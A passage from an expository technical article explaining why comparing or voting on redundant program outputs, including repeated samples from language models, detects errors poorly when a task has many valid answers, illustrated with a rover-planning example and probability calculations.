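# Why comparing redundant outputs fails to detect errors when many answers are valid, and which independent checks work instead

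## Redundancy, voting and what counts as a correct output

Engineers use output comparison to detect a computer's mistakes by having several programs perform the same task and another program check whether their answers match. They treat a mismatch as a sign of error and a match as a sign that the answers are correct, because they expect programs written by different people to seldom go wrong in exactly the same way. With three or more programs, a vote can also choose which answer to use. Some aircraft flight controls and railway signalling systems use this method.

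Comparing redundant outputs to detect errors assumes that two correct answers will be equal. This is true of a logarithm computed to seven decimal places, but two correct plans of action, computer programs, mathematical proofs or paragraphs of prose may have almost nothing in common. On such tasks a mismatch may mean only that there was more than one good answer, so engineers have to find the errors another way.

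A *version* is one of several programs that perform the same task. Here the word also covers a robot's planning software, or one of several answers a language model gives to the same question.

### From tables of logarithms to N-version programming

The idea of checking results by comparing them is older than the electronic computer. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (2011), a paper by Powell, Arlat and colleagues from the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, traces it to Dionysius Lardner, who described Charles Babbage's calculating engine in the *Edinburgh Review* of July 1834. (The article, *The calculating engine*, circulates under Babbage's name, but *Automatic Computation*, a history of Babbage's methods, identifies Lardner as the author.) The computers in the article are people who calculated the numerical tables that navigators and astronomers relied on. Lardner thought the surest check on their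 errors was to give the same calculation to "separate and independent computers", preferably using different methods. The French government had already done this for a large set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables. The mathematician Prony directed nearly a hundred computers, two or more of whom worked out each number, and each number was judged correct if their results agreed.

Comparison suited mathematical tables because each entry has one right value, so if two tables differ, at least one is wrong. When readers compared Taylor's *Logarithms*, published in London in 1792, with an independently calculated French manuscript, they found nineteen errors in Taylor, eighteen of them slips in carrying a digit. The checkers still needed a rounding rule. To four decimal places, 3.1415927 should become 3.1416, but a compiler who simply drops the later digits will write 3.1415. Before checking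 the proofs of his own tables against Callet's tables, Babbage therefore checked whether Callet's last figures followed the rounding rule.

Lardner also knew that agreement could mislead. Prony had many times received the same wrong number from three or more computers working independently. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that several versions make on the same input, and it has been a problem for the method ever since.

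The modern form dates from the 1970s. Engineers already ran identical copies of a computer side by side to guard against broken parts, but a mistake in the program would be in every copy, so the versions had to differ in design. This led to two schemes. In *N-version programming*, all the versions run and a vote on their results decides the output. In a *recovery block*, one version runs first and an *acceptance test* checks its result against stated requirements; another version runs only if the result fails. Unlike a vote, an acceptance test can check one version's output without comparing it with another's.

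The A320 airliner detects errors in its flight control computers by comparing redundant outputs. Powell and colleagues describe each computer as having two lanes, which run different programs for the same function on the same inputs. If their results diverge, the computer cuts off its own output and another computer takes over. The signalling system at Rome's Termini station takes a majority vote among three sections, whose software was written by separate teams in different programming languages. In designs like these, the specification that the versions share has to state when the comparison takes place and on which data. The comparison works if fault-free versions will agree on that data.

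### Faults, errors and failures

So far "mistake" has meant several different things. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard terms for them. A *fault* is the underlying cause, such as a wrong line of code. An *error* is the incorrect state that the fault causes inside the system. A *failure* is a departure from correct service that the system's user can observe. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* arranges the three in a chain. A fault, when activated, produces an error, the error propagates outward until it becomes a failure, and one component's failure can cause a fault in the next.

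Suppose a rover must photograph three rocks, A, B and C, and then return to its base, and it must photograph A before C. A program called the planner chooses the order, but the engineer who wrote its rules forgot the condition. The omission is a fault, which stays dormant until someone asks for A and C on the same trip. The planner may then choose the order C, B, A. That wrong plan in the rover's memory is an error of the rover. If the rover drives off to C, the mission has failed. Error detection aims to catch the wrong plan before the rover starts driving.

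The planner might also produce A, B, C by chance. The output is then correct despite the fault, so no check of that output could reveal it. Comparison and acceptance tests are both meant to detect wrong outputs, and finding the missing rule is a separate task.

A system can also fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, count this as a service failure, along with failure to comply with the specification. If the mission staff had never written down that A comes before C, a planner could follow its instructions exactly and still ruin the mission, and so could every other planner that different teams wrote from the same instructions.

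### One valid output or many

A *specification* defines which outputs are acceptable for each input. Mathematically, it is a relation, a set of pairs (*x*, *y*) in which *y* is an acceptable output for the input *x*. The *valid set* *V*(*x*) is the set of all acceptable outputs for a given *x*. An output *y* is correct exactly when it belongs to *V*(*x*).

If the task is to square a number, the valid set for the input 7 is {49}. Two correct programs must then return the same output, so if their outputs differ, at least one is wrong. The table-makers relied on such mismatches to find errors. Matching outputs can still be wrong, because both programs could return 48.

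The rover's valid set is larger. Three rocks allow six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. The condition that A precedes C rules out the last three, which leaves

*V* = {ABC, ACB, BAC}.

The specification leaves open where B goes, and two planners can use that freedom differently without either being at fault. Now suppose two planners that both lack the rule. If each always heads for the nearest remaining rock, and C is nearest to the base and B nearest to C, both will return CBA. The possible results of a comparison look like this:

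| First planner returns | Second planner returns | Outputs match? | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | ABC | yes | both |
| ABC | BAC | no | both |
| ABC | CBA | no | only ABC |
| CBA | CBA | yes | neither |

A program that checks only whether the plans match cannot distinguish two sound planners that disagree from a sound planner and a defective one that disagree, or two sound planners that agree from two defective ones that agree. The comparison tests whether *y*₁ = *y*₂, but the rover's safety depends on whether the plan it is about to follow is in *V*(*x*). A mismatch shows that at least one plan is invalid if *V*(*x*) has only one member, but not if it has three, because two different plans could then both be valid.

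All of this also holds for good planners and realistic examples, because the task's specification determines how many members *V*(*x*) has. Better programmers will not change that number.

### The oracle problem

Something other than matching then has to decide whether an output is correct. Software testers call any procedure that does this an *oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. It defines a test oracle as a predicate, a function that returns true or false depending on whether the system's behaviour is acceptable. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of obtaining an oracle.

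The survey measures every practical oracle against an imaginary one that always gives the right answer. A practical oracle is *sound* if it accepts only correct outputs and *complete* if it accepts all of them. An unsound oracle passes some wrong outputs (*false acceptances*), and an incomplete one fails some correct outputs (*false rejections*). In general no oracle can be both sound and complete, so choosing a check also means choosing which of these errors to tolerate, and how many.

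Some programs seem to have no oracle at all. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called certain programs "non-testable" because people had written them "in order to determine the answer in the first place". Davis and Weyuker proposed using a *pseudo-oracle*, a second program that someone else writes independently for the same task. The tester then compares the two programs' outputs. Testers therefore came to output comparison separately from designers of fault-tolerant systems, who use it to protect a running machine rather than to make up for the lack of a known answer.

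Barr and colleagues write both uses as formulas, which makes it plain what the comparison measures. A pseudo-oracle accepts when two different programs, given the same input, return outputs *o*₁ and *o*₂ with *o*₁ = *o*₂. For *N*-version programming with *k* versions, let *m*(*o*) be the number of versions that returned the output *o*. The oracle accepts when

max *m*(*o*) ≥ *t*,

where *t* is a threshold, set at *k*/2 rounded up if a majority is to decide. The valid set appears in neither formula. They count equal outputs, and equality stands in for correctness.

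With three planners, the threshold is 2. Suppose all three are correct and return ABC, ACB and BAC. Each plan occurs only once, so the oracle rejects them all, which is a false rejection. Now suppose one correct planner returns ABC and two that lack the rule return CBA. CBA occurs twice, so the oracle accepts it. A *plurality vote*, which drops the threshold and takes the output returned by the most versions, would also send the rover to C first. With the three correct planners, it would produce a three-way tie.

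The rover's planner is, however, testable in Weyuker's sense. Finding a good order may take a long search, but anyone who knows the rule can quickly see that CBA breaks it, without consulting a second planner. Tasks with many valid answers are often hard to solve but easier to check. The checker needs the rule in usable form, though, and in practice that is often missing. According to the survey, most testers in industry have no formal specification and must inspect outputs by hand.

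Some oracles need no specification of the particular task. The survey calls them *implicit* because they rely on general knowledge, such as the fact that a crash is nearly always a fault. An implicit oracle would detect a planner that crashes, but it would accept CBA because that plan looks normal to anyone who does not know the rule.

### Why planners need independent checks

The LAAS group ran into this problem while building planners for autonomous robots. Their kind of planner combines a *domain model*, which describes the objects, the possible actions and the constraints on them, with an engine that searches the model for a plan that reaches the goals. The group wanted to tolerate faults in the domain model, such as the missing rule about A and C in the example. Powell and colleagues ruled out N-version programming because there are often many valid plans, which can be "quite dissimilar".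 They wrote that comparing the plans of redundant planners is therefore "not a viable option", so errors have to be detected by independent means.

They state this as a premise of their design and give no figures for how often two sound planners disagreed. The premise is plausible even without figures, because the hardest mission in their tests had five places to photograph, which already allows 120 orders. The rover also had to communicate with an orbiter during four set periods and get round obstacles on the way. Planners of this type are designed to leave some choices open so that the robot can adapt to what it finds. An exact comparison would succeed only if two planners made the same choice at every open point.

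The group still uses redundancy, but for recovery. Their system keeps two planners with different domain models and switches to the second when a check finds a problem with the first one's plan or its execution. Error detection no longer depends on the second planner's output.

An acceptance test must be independent of the planner's domain model as well as of the other planner's output. Suppose a test examines each plan before the rover moves but takes its list of constraints from that model. If the model lacks the rule that A precedes C, the test will pass CBA every time, because CBA satisfies every constraint on the list. To catch the error, the test needs a *separate specification*, a statement of the requirements written independently of the model, code or data behind the plan.

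## How correct programs come to give different answers

The rover has three valid plans (ABC, ACB and BAC), and which one a sound planner returns depends on details its programmer may hardly have thought about. Even on tasks where the specification seems to allow only one answer, correct programs can disagree because they read sensors at different moments or round numbers differently.

### Choices that the specification leaves open

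Sometimes two correct programs give different answers only because they break a tie differently, and their code may differ by a single comparison sign. Suppose the rover has photographed rock A, and rocks B and C are equally far away. A planner that always picks the nearest remaining rock goes through the list and keeps the closest one so far. If it switches to a new rock only when that rock is strictly closer, it keeps B and returns ABC. If it also switches when the distances are equal, it ends up with C and returns ACB.

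Search order has the same effect. Many planners stop at the first valid plan they find. A planner that tries the orders alphabetically returns ABC, while one that tries them in reverse rejects CBA, CAB and BCA, then returns BAC. Realistic missions have too many possible orders to try them all, so planners use heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which options to try first. One heuristic might favour nearby rocks, and another might favour distant ones so that the rover finishes close to its base.

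Two domain models can also describe the same terrain differently without either being wrong. One engineer might include a sandy shortcut from A to C and mark it as slow, while another leaves it out as not worth the risk. The first planner may then go straight from A to C, and the second may go through B. Powell and colleagues gave their two planners different domain models on purpose, which makes even correct plans less likely to match.

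A planner that makes random choices can even disagree with itself. Suppose it picks each rock at random from those that the rule allows next. It starts with A or B, with equal probability. After B it has to take A, and after A it takes B or C with equal probability. It therefore returns BAC half the time and ABC and ACB a quarter of the time each. The probability that two runs match is

(1/2)² + (1/4)² + (1/4)² = 3/8.

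An exact comparison would report a mismatch in five of every eight pairs of runs, even though the program is correct. Language models also choose words by random sampling, so the same question can produce a differently worded answer each time.

Some questions have several separate right answers. The equation *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0 has the solutions 2 and 3, and a program asked for "a solution" may return either. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter of Laura Pullum's textbook on software fault tolerance, uses equations as its example. The usual algorithms often find different solutions, and even the same algorithm may do so from different starting points. Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step, reaches 2 if it starts at 0 and 3 if it starts at 5. Allowing a small difference between answers doesn't help, because a tolerance wide enough to treat 2 and 3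 as equal would also accept 2.5, which is wrong.

### Programs that read the world at different moments

Two programs that control the same machine seldom run exactly in step. If an aircraft is climbing at ten metres a second and one program reads the altimeter a tenth of a second after the other, their readings will differ by a metre. Each reading is correct for the moment it was taken, but the programs have received different inputs, so their correct outputs may also differ.

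Engineers sometimes give redundant programs data from different moments on purpose. Shepherd, Martin and Morris proposed this for two versions, hoping that a difficult input would not make both fail at once, according to a paper by Paul Ammann and John Knight in Knight's report *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987). The system then has to correct for the time difference before it can vote on the outputs.

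The order of events can vary too. If Ann and Ben try to book the last seat on a train at almost the same time, one copy of the booking program may receive Ann's request first and another may receive Ben's first. Either result is acceptable, but the copies now hold different passenger lists. Ammann and Knight also cite Jim Gray's observation that a commercial system sometimes failed on a set of inputs and then succeeded on the same inputs, because the events occurred in a different order the second time.

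### The consistent comparison problem

Rounding usually does little harm by itself. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order may get slightly different totals, but a checker can allow for small differences. Rounding can cause more serious disagreement when a program uses a rounded number to make a decision. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1987) called this the *consistent comparison problem* and published a second paper with the same title in 1989.

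Suppose the rover's outward drive has three legs: 62.4 metres from the base to A, 41.2 from A to B and 16.6 from B to C. The specification has a rule about long drives. If the outward drive is longer than 120 metres, the rover must make two trips and recharge at the base after photographing A. Otherwise it makes one trip. To make the rounding easy to see, let the computer keep only three significant digits after each step. (Real computers keep more, which makes the differences smaller without removing them.)

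Version 1 adds the legs in the order of travel. It rounds 62.4 + 41.2 = 103.6 to 104, then rounds 104 + 16.6 = 120.6 to 121. Version 2 starts from the last leg. It gets 16.6 + 41.2 = 57.8, then rounds 57.8 + 62.4 = 120.2 to 120. Version 1 therefore plans two trips and version 2 plans one. The two totals differ by less than one percent, but no small adjustment turns one plan into the other. If the distances on the map may be off by a metre, either plan is good enough for the rover.

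With three versions and one such decision, a vote would still work. There are only two branches, so at least two versions must take the same one, and both are acceptable. To address this, Pullum's chapter adds a second decision. Suppose version 3 also gets 120 metres and plans one trip. The specification now requires versions 2 and 3 to calculate the battery charge left at C, and to delay the start until noon if it is less than 30 percent. Driving uses 0.583 percent of the charge per metre.

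Version 2 multiplies the total length by this rate. It gets 69.96, which it rounds to 70.0, leaving 30.0 percent, so the rover can start at once. Version 3 works leg by leg and gets 36.4, 24.0 and 9.68. These add up to 70.1 after rounding, which leaves 29.9 percent, so the rover has to wait.

| Version | Computed length | Charge left at C | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 m | not needed | two trips, with a recharge |
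| 2 | 120 m | 30.0% | one trip, starting at once |
| 3 | 120 m | 29.9% | one trip, starting at noon |

The vote is now split among three different plans with no majority, although no version contains a fault. A rover with only one of these programs would have driven off without trouble, so the redundancy caused the failure.

How long such a disagreement lasts depends on what the programs store. If each output depends only on the current inputs, the versions will usually agree again as soon as the inputs move away from the threshold. Some programs also store a state, such as an aircraft's flight mode, which may depend on the aircraft's height. Two versions may select different modes near the height boundary, but they will soon agree if they keep checking the height. If a program never revisits a decision, the outputs may differ indefinitely. This can happen when one version marks a sensor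 as failed and ignores it from then on, while another keeps using it.

### Why rounding and tolerances only move the boundary

Making the comparison less strict moves the boundary between one trip and two, but versions can still disagree near it. If every version treats a length within one metre of 120 as equal to 120, and plans two trips only above 121, then computed lengths of 120 and 121 both lead to one trip. But a slightly longer drive that one version computes as 121 and another as 122 will still lead to different plans. Rounding to the nearest ten metres has the same weakness. It turns both 120 and 121 into 120, but it turns 124 into 120 and 125 into 130.

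A more sophisticated rule cannot avoid this. Suppose each version applies a rule to its own computed length, without seeing the others' lengths, and the rule always gives the same result for two lengths one metre apart. It must then give the same result for 120 and 121, for 121 and 122, and so on, which means it gives the same result for every length. The rover would make the same number of trips for a drive of one metre as for a drive of a thousand.

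Brilliant, Knight and Leveson proved a theorem, reproduced in Pullum's chapter, about algorithms that shorten *n*-bit integers to *m* bits. When *m* + *k* ≤ *n*, the only such algorithm that always gives the same result for two integers differing by less than 2^*k* is one that gives the same result for every integer.

The theorem shows that versions working alone cannot be guaranteed to agree on every input. It does not establish how often they will disagree, and small rounding differences do not affect the decision when values are far from any threshold. The theorem also does not apply if the versions exchange their values before deciding, which is one of several remedies that have drawbacks. According to Pullum's chapter, the problem has occurred in several experiments with N-version programming, but its probability depends heavily on the application and there is no general way to estimate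 it.

### Tasks that seem to have one right answer

The rule about long drives seems to have a single right answer. The exact length is 120.2 metres, which is more than 120, so the rover should make two trips. Version 2 computed the more accurate length but still took the other branch. In their 1989 paper, Brilliant and colleagues pointed out that correct versions can return completely different outputs in cases like this, where the task "does not apparently have multiple correct solutions".

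To restore a single answer, a specification would have to prescribe every calculation down to the last bit, including the order in which to add the legs. Pullum doubts that anyone could write one. Such a specification would also remove much of the design diversity that makes several versions worth having. A workable specification has to accept small rounding differences and the decisions that follow from them. *V*(*x*) from the previous section then has one member for most drives and several for drives close to 120 metres.

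People who analyse numerical programs meet the same difficulty when they compare a single program's calculation on a computer with the same calculation in exact arithmetic. *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations* (2013) calls a decision an *unstable test* if the two calculations can take different branches. In its example, the exact value of *x* is 2 and the computer's value is 2 + *u*, where *u* is a tiny rounding error. The exact calculation takes a branch that adds 2 and ends at 4. The computer takes the other branch, which leaves *x* unchanged, and ends at 2 + *u*, so the tiny error has grown to nearly 2. Unstable tests are still hard to analyse, and the method in *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) can bound the rounding error of a program with branches only when both calculations take the same branch.

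The consistent comparison problem is one case of what Pullum calls *multiple correct results*, where the same input has two or more correct answers. Pullum (1993), in *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, names three causes: the consistent comparison problem, limited-precision arithmetic in general, and tasks that really have several solutions. The rover's choice between ABC and BAC is an example of the third. Researchers had done little work on such tasks, and Pullum considered the lack of a way to handle multiple correct results one of the main limits on N-version programming. When a vote fails because the correct answers differ, her later chapter calls the outcome an "undetected success".

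### Two formulas for one angle

An experiment by Knight and Leveson shows how a tolerance meant to hide harmless differences can create new ones. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they had 27 students each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In an earlier experiment with the same task, programs had seemed to fail only because they did their calculations in a different order. Knight and Leveson therefore told the students to make every comparison of real numbers with a supplied function, REALCOMPARE, which compares two numbers to six significant digits.

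Four of the students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. For the angles between two lines, this makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can when values are rounded to six digits, because the cosine hardly changes near 180 degrees. The angles 3.1410 and 3.1412 radians are clearly different, but both cosines round to −1.00000. Each of the four programs disagreed with the reference program in 71 to 206 of a million tests. Knight and Leveson blamed the programmers' poor grasp of numerical analysis, which is reasonable because the specification told them to compare angles.

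Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe a case in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* where the programmer is harder to blame. They gave AI coding agents the same specification and counted a program as failing whenever its output differed from a reference program's. One condition is met when three points form an angle smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, where ε is supplied with the data. An angle can be measured in either direction, as θ or as 2π − θ. The reference program measured the smaller angle and compared it with π − ε, while some programs written with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the larger one and compared it with π + ε. In exact arithmetic the two methods always agree, since θ < π − ε exactly when 2π − θ > π + ε.

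Now let ε be 2.5 and θ be 0.641591. The lower limit, π − ε, is 0.641593 to six digits, which is larger than the angle, so the condition holds. Measured the other way round, the angle is 5.641594, which rounds to 5.64159 at six digits. The upper limit, π + ε, also rounds to 5.64159, so REALCOMPARE treats the two as equal and the condition does not hold. The results differ because six significant digits reach the sixth decimal place for a number between 0.1 and 1, but only the fifth for a number between 1 and 10. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen digits, would have given the same result both ways.

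The Gemini programs were counted as wrong because they used one formula for the angle and the reference program used the other. Ron and colleagues attribute these failures to an ambiguity in the specification, but its glossary allows programmers to measure the angle in either direction, so the Gemini programs' formula was permitted.

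## What agreement and disagreement reveal, in probabilities

When two planners return different plans for the rover, the mission staff want to know how likely it is that at least one is wrong. That probability depends on how often sound planners disagree, and therefore on how many valid plans there are. With a few assumptions, the calculation is short.

### After a mismatch

Suppose two versions each give a wrong answer 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The task has *m* valid answers, and a version that answers correctly is equally likely to return any of them. Suppose also that two wrong answers never match, which favors output comparison because every error then produces a mismatch.

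Before comparing the outputs, an engineer knows that both versions are right with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so at least one is wrong with probability 0.0975.

Out of 10,000 tasks, at least one version is wrong on 975, and the outputs differ on all of these. Both versions are right on the other 9,025, where the second has one chance in *m* of returning the same answer as the first. If there is only one valid answer, all 9,025 pairs match, so every mismatch means that at least one version is wrong.

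The rover has three valid plans, so only a third of the correct pairs match and about 6,017 differ. The engineer sees 6,992 mismatches, of which 975 involve an error. That is 13.9 percent. With twenty valid answers, 8,574 of the correct pairs differ, and the share falls to 975 in 9,549, or 10.2 percent. If *e* is the probability that a version is wrong, the general formula is

P(error | mismatch) = [1 − (1 − *e*)²] / [1 − (1 − *e*)²/*m*].

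With twenty valid answers, the two plans disagree on 95 percent of tasks, and a disagreement raises the chance that at least one plan is wrong from 9.75 to 10.2 percent. The rover will follow only one of the plans, and the chance that this plan is wrong rises from 5 to 5.2 percent, which is too small an increase to justify stopping a mission.

A mismatch multiplies the odds of an error (the number of tasks with an error divided by the number without one) by *m*/(*m* − 1), which is 1.5 for three valid answers and about 1.05 for twenty. This factor does not depend on the error rate, so a mismatch is no stronger as evidence when the versions are wrong more often. With twenty valid answers and versions that are each wrong 30 percent of the time, a mismatch raises the chance of at least one error from 51 percent to 52.3 percent.

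### After a match

Under these assumptions, a match proves that both versions are right, because wrong answers never match. Vouk and McAllister (1991), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, cite a similar result showing that two matching outputs are enough to accept an answer, however many versions are running, if there are very many possible outputs and the versions fail independently.

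But versions sometimes make the same mistake, as Prony's human computers did. Suppose each version is still wrong on 5 percent of tasks, but both are wrong on 1 percent, always with the same answer. (If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.25 percent.) Exactly one version is wrong on 8 percent of tasks, and both are right on the remaining 91 percent.

Out of 10,000 tasks, 100 now produce a matching pair of wrong answers. If there is one valid answer, the 9,100 correct pairs all match too, so an error lies behind 100 of 9,200 matches, or 1.1 percent. If there are twenty valid answers, only 455 of the correct pairs match. The 100 shared errors are then part of just 555 matches, and the chance of error after a match is 18 percent:

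P(error | match) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.91/*m*).

Correct pairs now seldom match, so shared errors make up a larger part of the matches, even though the versions make no more shared errors than before.

The table gives the chance that at least one version is wrong, under each set of assumptions.

| Valid answers | After a mismatch, independent errors | After a mismatch, some shared errors | After a match, some shared errors |
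|---|---|---|---|
| Before comparing | 9.75% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 13.9% | 11.7% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 10.8% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 8.5% | 18.0% |

With nine valid answers and some shared errors, comparing outputs doesn't help detect errors. The chance of an error is 9 percent before the comparison and stays at 9 percent whether or not the outputs match. Correct pairs match one time in nine, and so do pairs that contain an error, because shared errors make up 1 of the 9 percentage points. With more than nine valid answers, a match makes an error more likely and a mismatch makes it slightly less likely, which is the reverse of the usual reading. An engineer who treats a match as confirmation could then be most confident in outputs with twice the usual chance of error.

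### Which assumptions matter

Comparing outputs helps detect errors only if correct pairs match at a different rate from pairs that contain an error, and the bigger the difference, the more an engineer learns. Where an oracle exists, an engineer can measure both rates by running the versions on tasks the oracle can judge and counting the matches in each group. This is worth doing before relying on a comparison, because the numbers above are sensitive to their assumptions.

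How much a match tells us depends mostly on whether the errors are independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong together about 5 times in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden variables that determine their errors, this happens about 5 times in 10,000, or ten thousand times as often, even though each adviser is still right 70 percent of the time.

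Real versions also tend to prefer some valid answers to others. If a correct version returns the valid answers with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., *p*ₘ, two such versions match with probability

*p*₁² + *p*₂² + ... + *p*ₘ²,

and this sum takes the place of 1/*m* in the formulas. For the planner that chooses its next rock at random, it was 3/8. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the reciprocal of such a sum the *effective number of answers*. They calculate it over everything a language model returns, right or wrong, but it works equally well for the valid answers alone. The random planner has three valid plans and an effective number of 8/3, or about 2.7.

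Comparing outputs can detect errors better when correct versions strongly prefer one valid answer. Suppose a task has twenty valid answers, but correct versions return one of them 80 percent of the time and divide the rest equally among the other nineteen. The effective number of valid answers is then 1.6. With independent errors, the chance of error after a mismatch is 23 percent, compared with 10.2 percent when all twenty answers are equally popular. With some shared errors, the chance of error after a match is 1.7 percent, compared with 18 percent. The sum of the squared probabilities of the valid answers is smallest when all are equally popular, so the table shows the worst case for versions with the same preferences.

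The problem can be even worse when versions prefer different valid answers. Of the two planners that break ties differently, one always returns ABC when it is right, and the other always returns ACB. Although there are only two valid answers, the planners never match when both are right, so any match must be a shared error. On a task like this, the design differences meant to prevent shared errors also prevent matches on correct answers.

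### The number of possible outputs

The number of possible wrong answers also affects how easily two errors coincide. On a yes-or-no question with one right answer, two wrong versions must match. In *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) calculated how this affects voting. The *output space* is the set of all outputs a version could return, valid or not, and *r* is its size. They assumed that one output is correct, the versions err independently and are equally reliable, and all wrong outputs are equally likely. Their system takes a plurality vote and breaks ties at random.

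They proved that when a certain majority of the versions agree, the probability that they are right approaches 1 as versions are added only if each version is right with probability greater than 1/*r*. This condition is mild, since a random guess would be right with probability 1/*r*. If each version is right less often than that, adding versions makes the vote worse. Suppose fifteen versions are each right 40 percent of the time. With two possible outputs, the vote is right only 21 percent of the time. With three, it is right 53 percent of the time, because the errors are split between two wrong outputs at 30 percent each, which makes the correct output the most likely.

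The same thing happened with real programs. Vouk and McAllister ran combinations of twenty independently written programs on 500 tests. One group of five reached a correct majority on only 285 tests, but a plurality vote gave the right answer on 475.

Now let *m* of the *r* outputs be valid and equally popular. If a version is right with probability *p*, each valid output has probability *p*/*m* and each wrong one (1 − *p*)/(*r* − *m*). The valid outputs are more common when

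*p* > *m*/*r*.

There are six possible orders for the rover's three rocks. If only one order were valid, voting would work only if the planners were right more than a sixth of the time. With three valid orders, they must be right more than half the time. A looser specification makes a valid plan easier to find, but it also raises the reliability that voting requires.

A large output space helps only if the errors spread out over it. McAllister and colleagues simulated five versions that were each right 95 percent of the time. With four possible outputs and evenly spread errors, the vote failed in about 6 of every 100,000 cases. They then allowed eleven possible outputs but made one wrong output account for 99.9 percent of the errors. The vote then failed in about 116 of every 100,000 cases, as often as with only two possible outputs. Changing a language model can also make its errors more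 concentrated. Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that switching on a model's reasoning mode made two wrong answers more likely to coincide.

*Which Answers Agree?* by Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) gives an example of how much this spread matters. Twenty stored answers to a question include eight copies of the right answer and twelve wrong ones. A voter draws nine of the twenty at random and takes the most common answer. The vote is right 20.5 percent of the time if the twelve wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8 percent of the time if they are all different.

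A vote only counts equal outputs, so swapping which answers are right and wrong in this example doesn't change its result. If the eight matching answers are wrong and the other twelve are valid but all different, most of the stored answers are right, but the vote returns the wrong one 97.8 percent of the time.

### When more samples make the vote worse

People who use language models often ask the same question many times and take a plurality vote. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers to a question are right, but they are split evenly among ten valid answers, so each appears 6 percent of the time. One wrong answer appears 15 percent of the time, and the remaining 25 percent are other wrong answers, each too rare to win. With many samples, the vote will usually pick the wrong answer that appears 15 percent of the time, even though most of the model's answers are right.

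A single sample is right 60 percent of the time, but in a hundred samples the common wrong answer will appear about fifteen times and each valid answer about six times. In a small sample, a valid answer may be the most frequent by chance. With more samples, the counts approach these proportions and the wrong answer becomes the most frequent.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a bound on how long the luck can last. If the most common answer is wrong and has probability *u*, and a right answer has probability *v*, then a vote on *n* independent samples returns the right answer with probability at most

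(1 − (√*u* − √*v*)²)ⁿ.

For *u* = 0.15 and *v* = 0.06, the number in the outer brackets is about 0.98. Adding up the bounds for the ten valid answers shows that the vote has at most a 17 percent chance of being right after 200 samples, 2.2 percent after 300 and 0.04 percent after 500. The vote is then almost always wrong, even though each sample has a 60 percent chance of being right. If that 60 percent had all gone to one valid answer, the same wrong answer would have had less than a 0.03 percent chance of tying or beating it after 50 samples.

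The vote settles on a valid answer as long as at least one valid answer is more common than every wrong one. If the valid answers are equally common, 60/*m* must be greater than 15, so the vote works with three valid answers, ties with four and fails with five. Three valid answers still require more samples than one. According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), the number of samples a vote needs grows, in the worst case, as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two most likely answers. One valid answer at 60 percent leads the wrong answer by 45 points, but three at 20 percent each lead it by only 5. A gap nine times smaller could require about 81 times as many samples, though the real increase is smaller because any of the three valid answers can win.

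Unequal popularity can also help here. If one of the ten valid answers appeared 20 percent of the time and the other nine shared another 40 percent, the vote would correctly select the popular one. A large vote depends only on whether the most popular valid answer is more common than any wrong answer, whereas a comparison of two versions depends on the popularity of every valid answer.

### The modal ceiling

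Bay and Yearick proved that a plurality vote on independent samples converges to the *mode*, the most common answer, as long as no other answer is equally common. As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy on a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions whose mode is correct, a limit they call the *modal ceiling*. Meanwhile, the chance that at least one sample is right keeps growing. When a small Llama model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times, at least one answer was right for 88 percent of the problems, but the vote was right for only 45 percent.

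Bay and Yearick assume that each problem has one correct answer. This guarantees that the correct answer wins the vote if it makes up more than half of the samples, because no wrong answer can be more common. In their data, the vote often succeeded without that majority too. More than half of its successes came on problems that the model got right less than half the time, because the wrong answers were scattered.

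The guarantee fails when a question has several valid answers. The model with ten valid answers is right 60 percent of the time, but its most common answer is still wrong, which could not happen with only one correct answer. To restore the guarantee, the voting procedure would have to identify the ten valid answers as equivalent and count them together. Their combined 60 percent would then beat the wrong answer's 15 percent.

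## Repeated sampling of language models on questions with several right answers

People often sample a language model many times and use the agreement between samples to choose an answer and to estimate how much to trust it. Researchers developed both uses on questions with one right answer, and the second is now a common way to look for a model's errors.

### From a vote to a warning sign

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to write out its reasoning before its answer. They sampled 40 outputs for each question and took a plurality vote on the final answers alone. They called this method *self-consistency*.

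One math question describes a 60-mile bicycle trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM model always chose the most likely next word, it answered 40, which ignores the last 15 miles. Two sampled outputs gave the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45, then subtracted 20.

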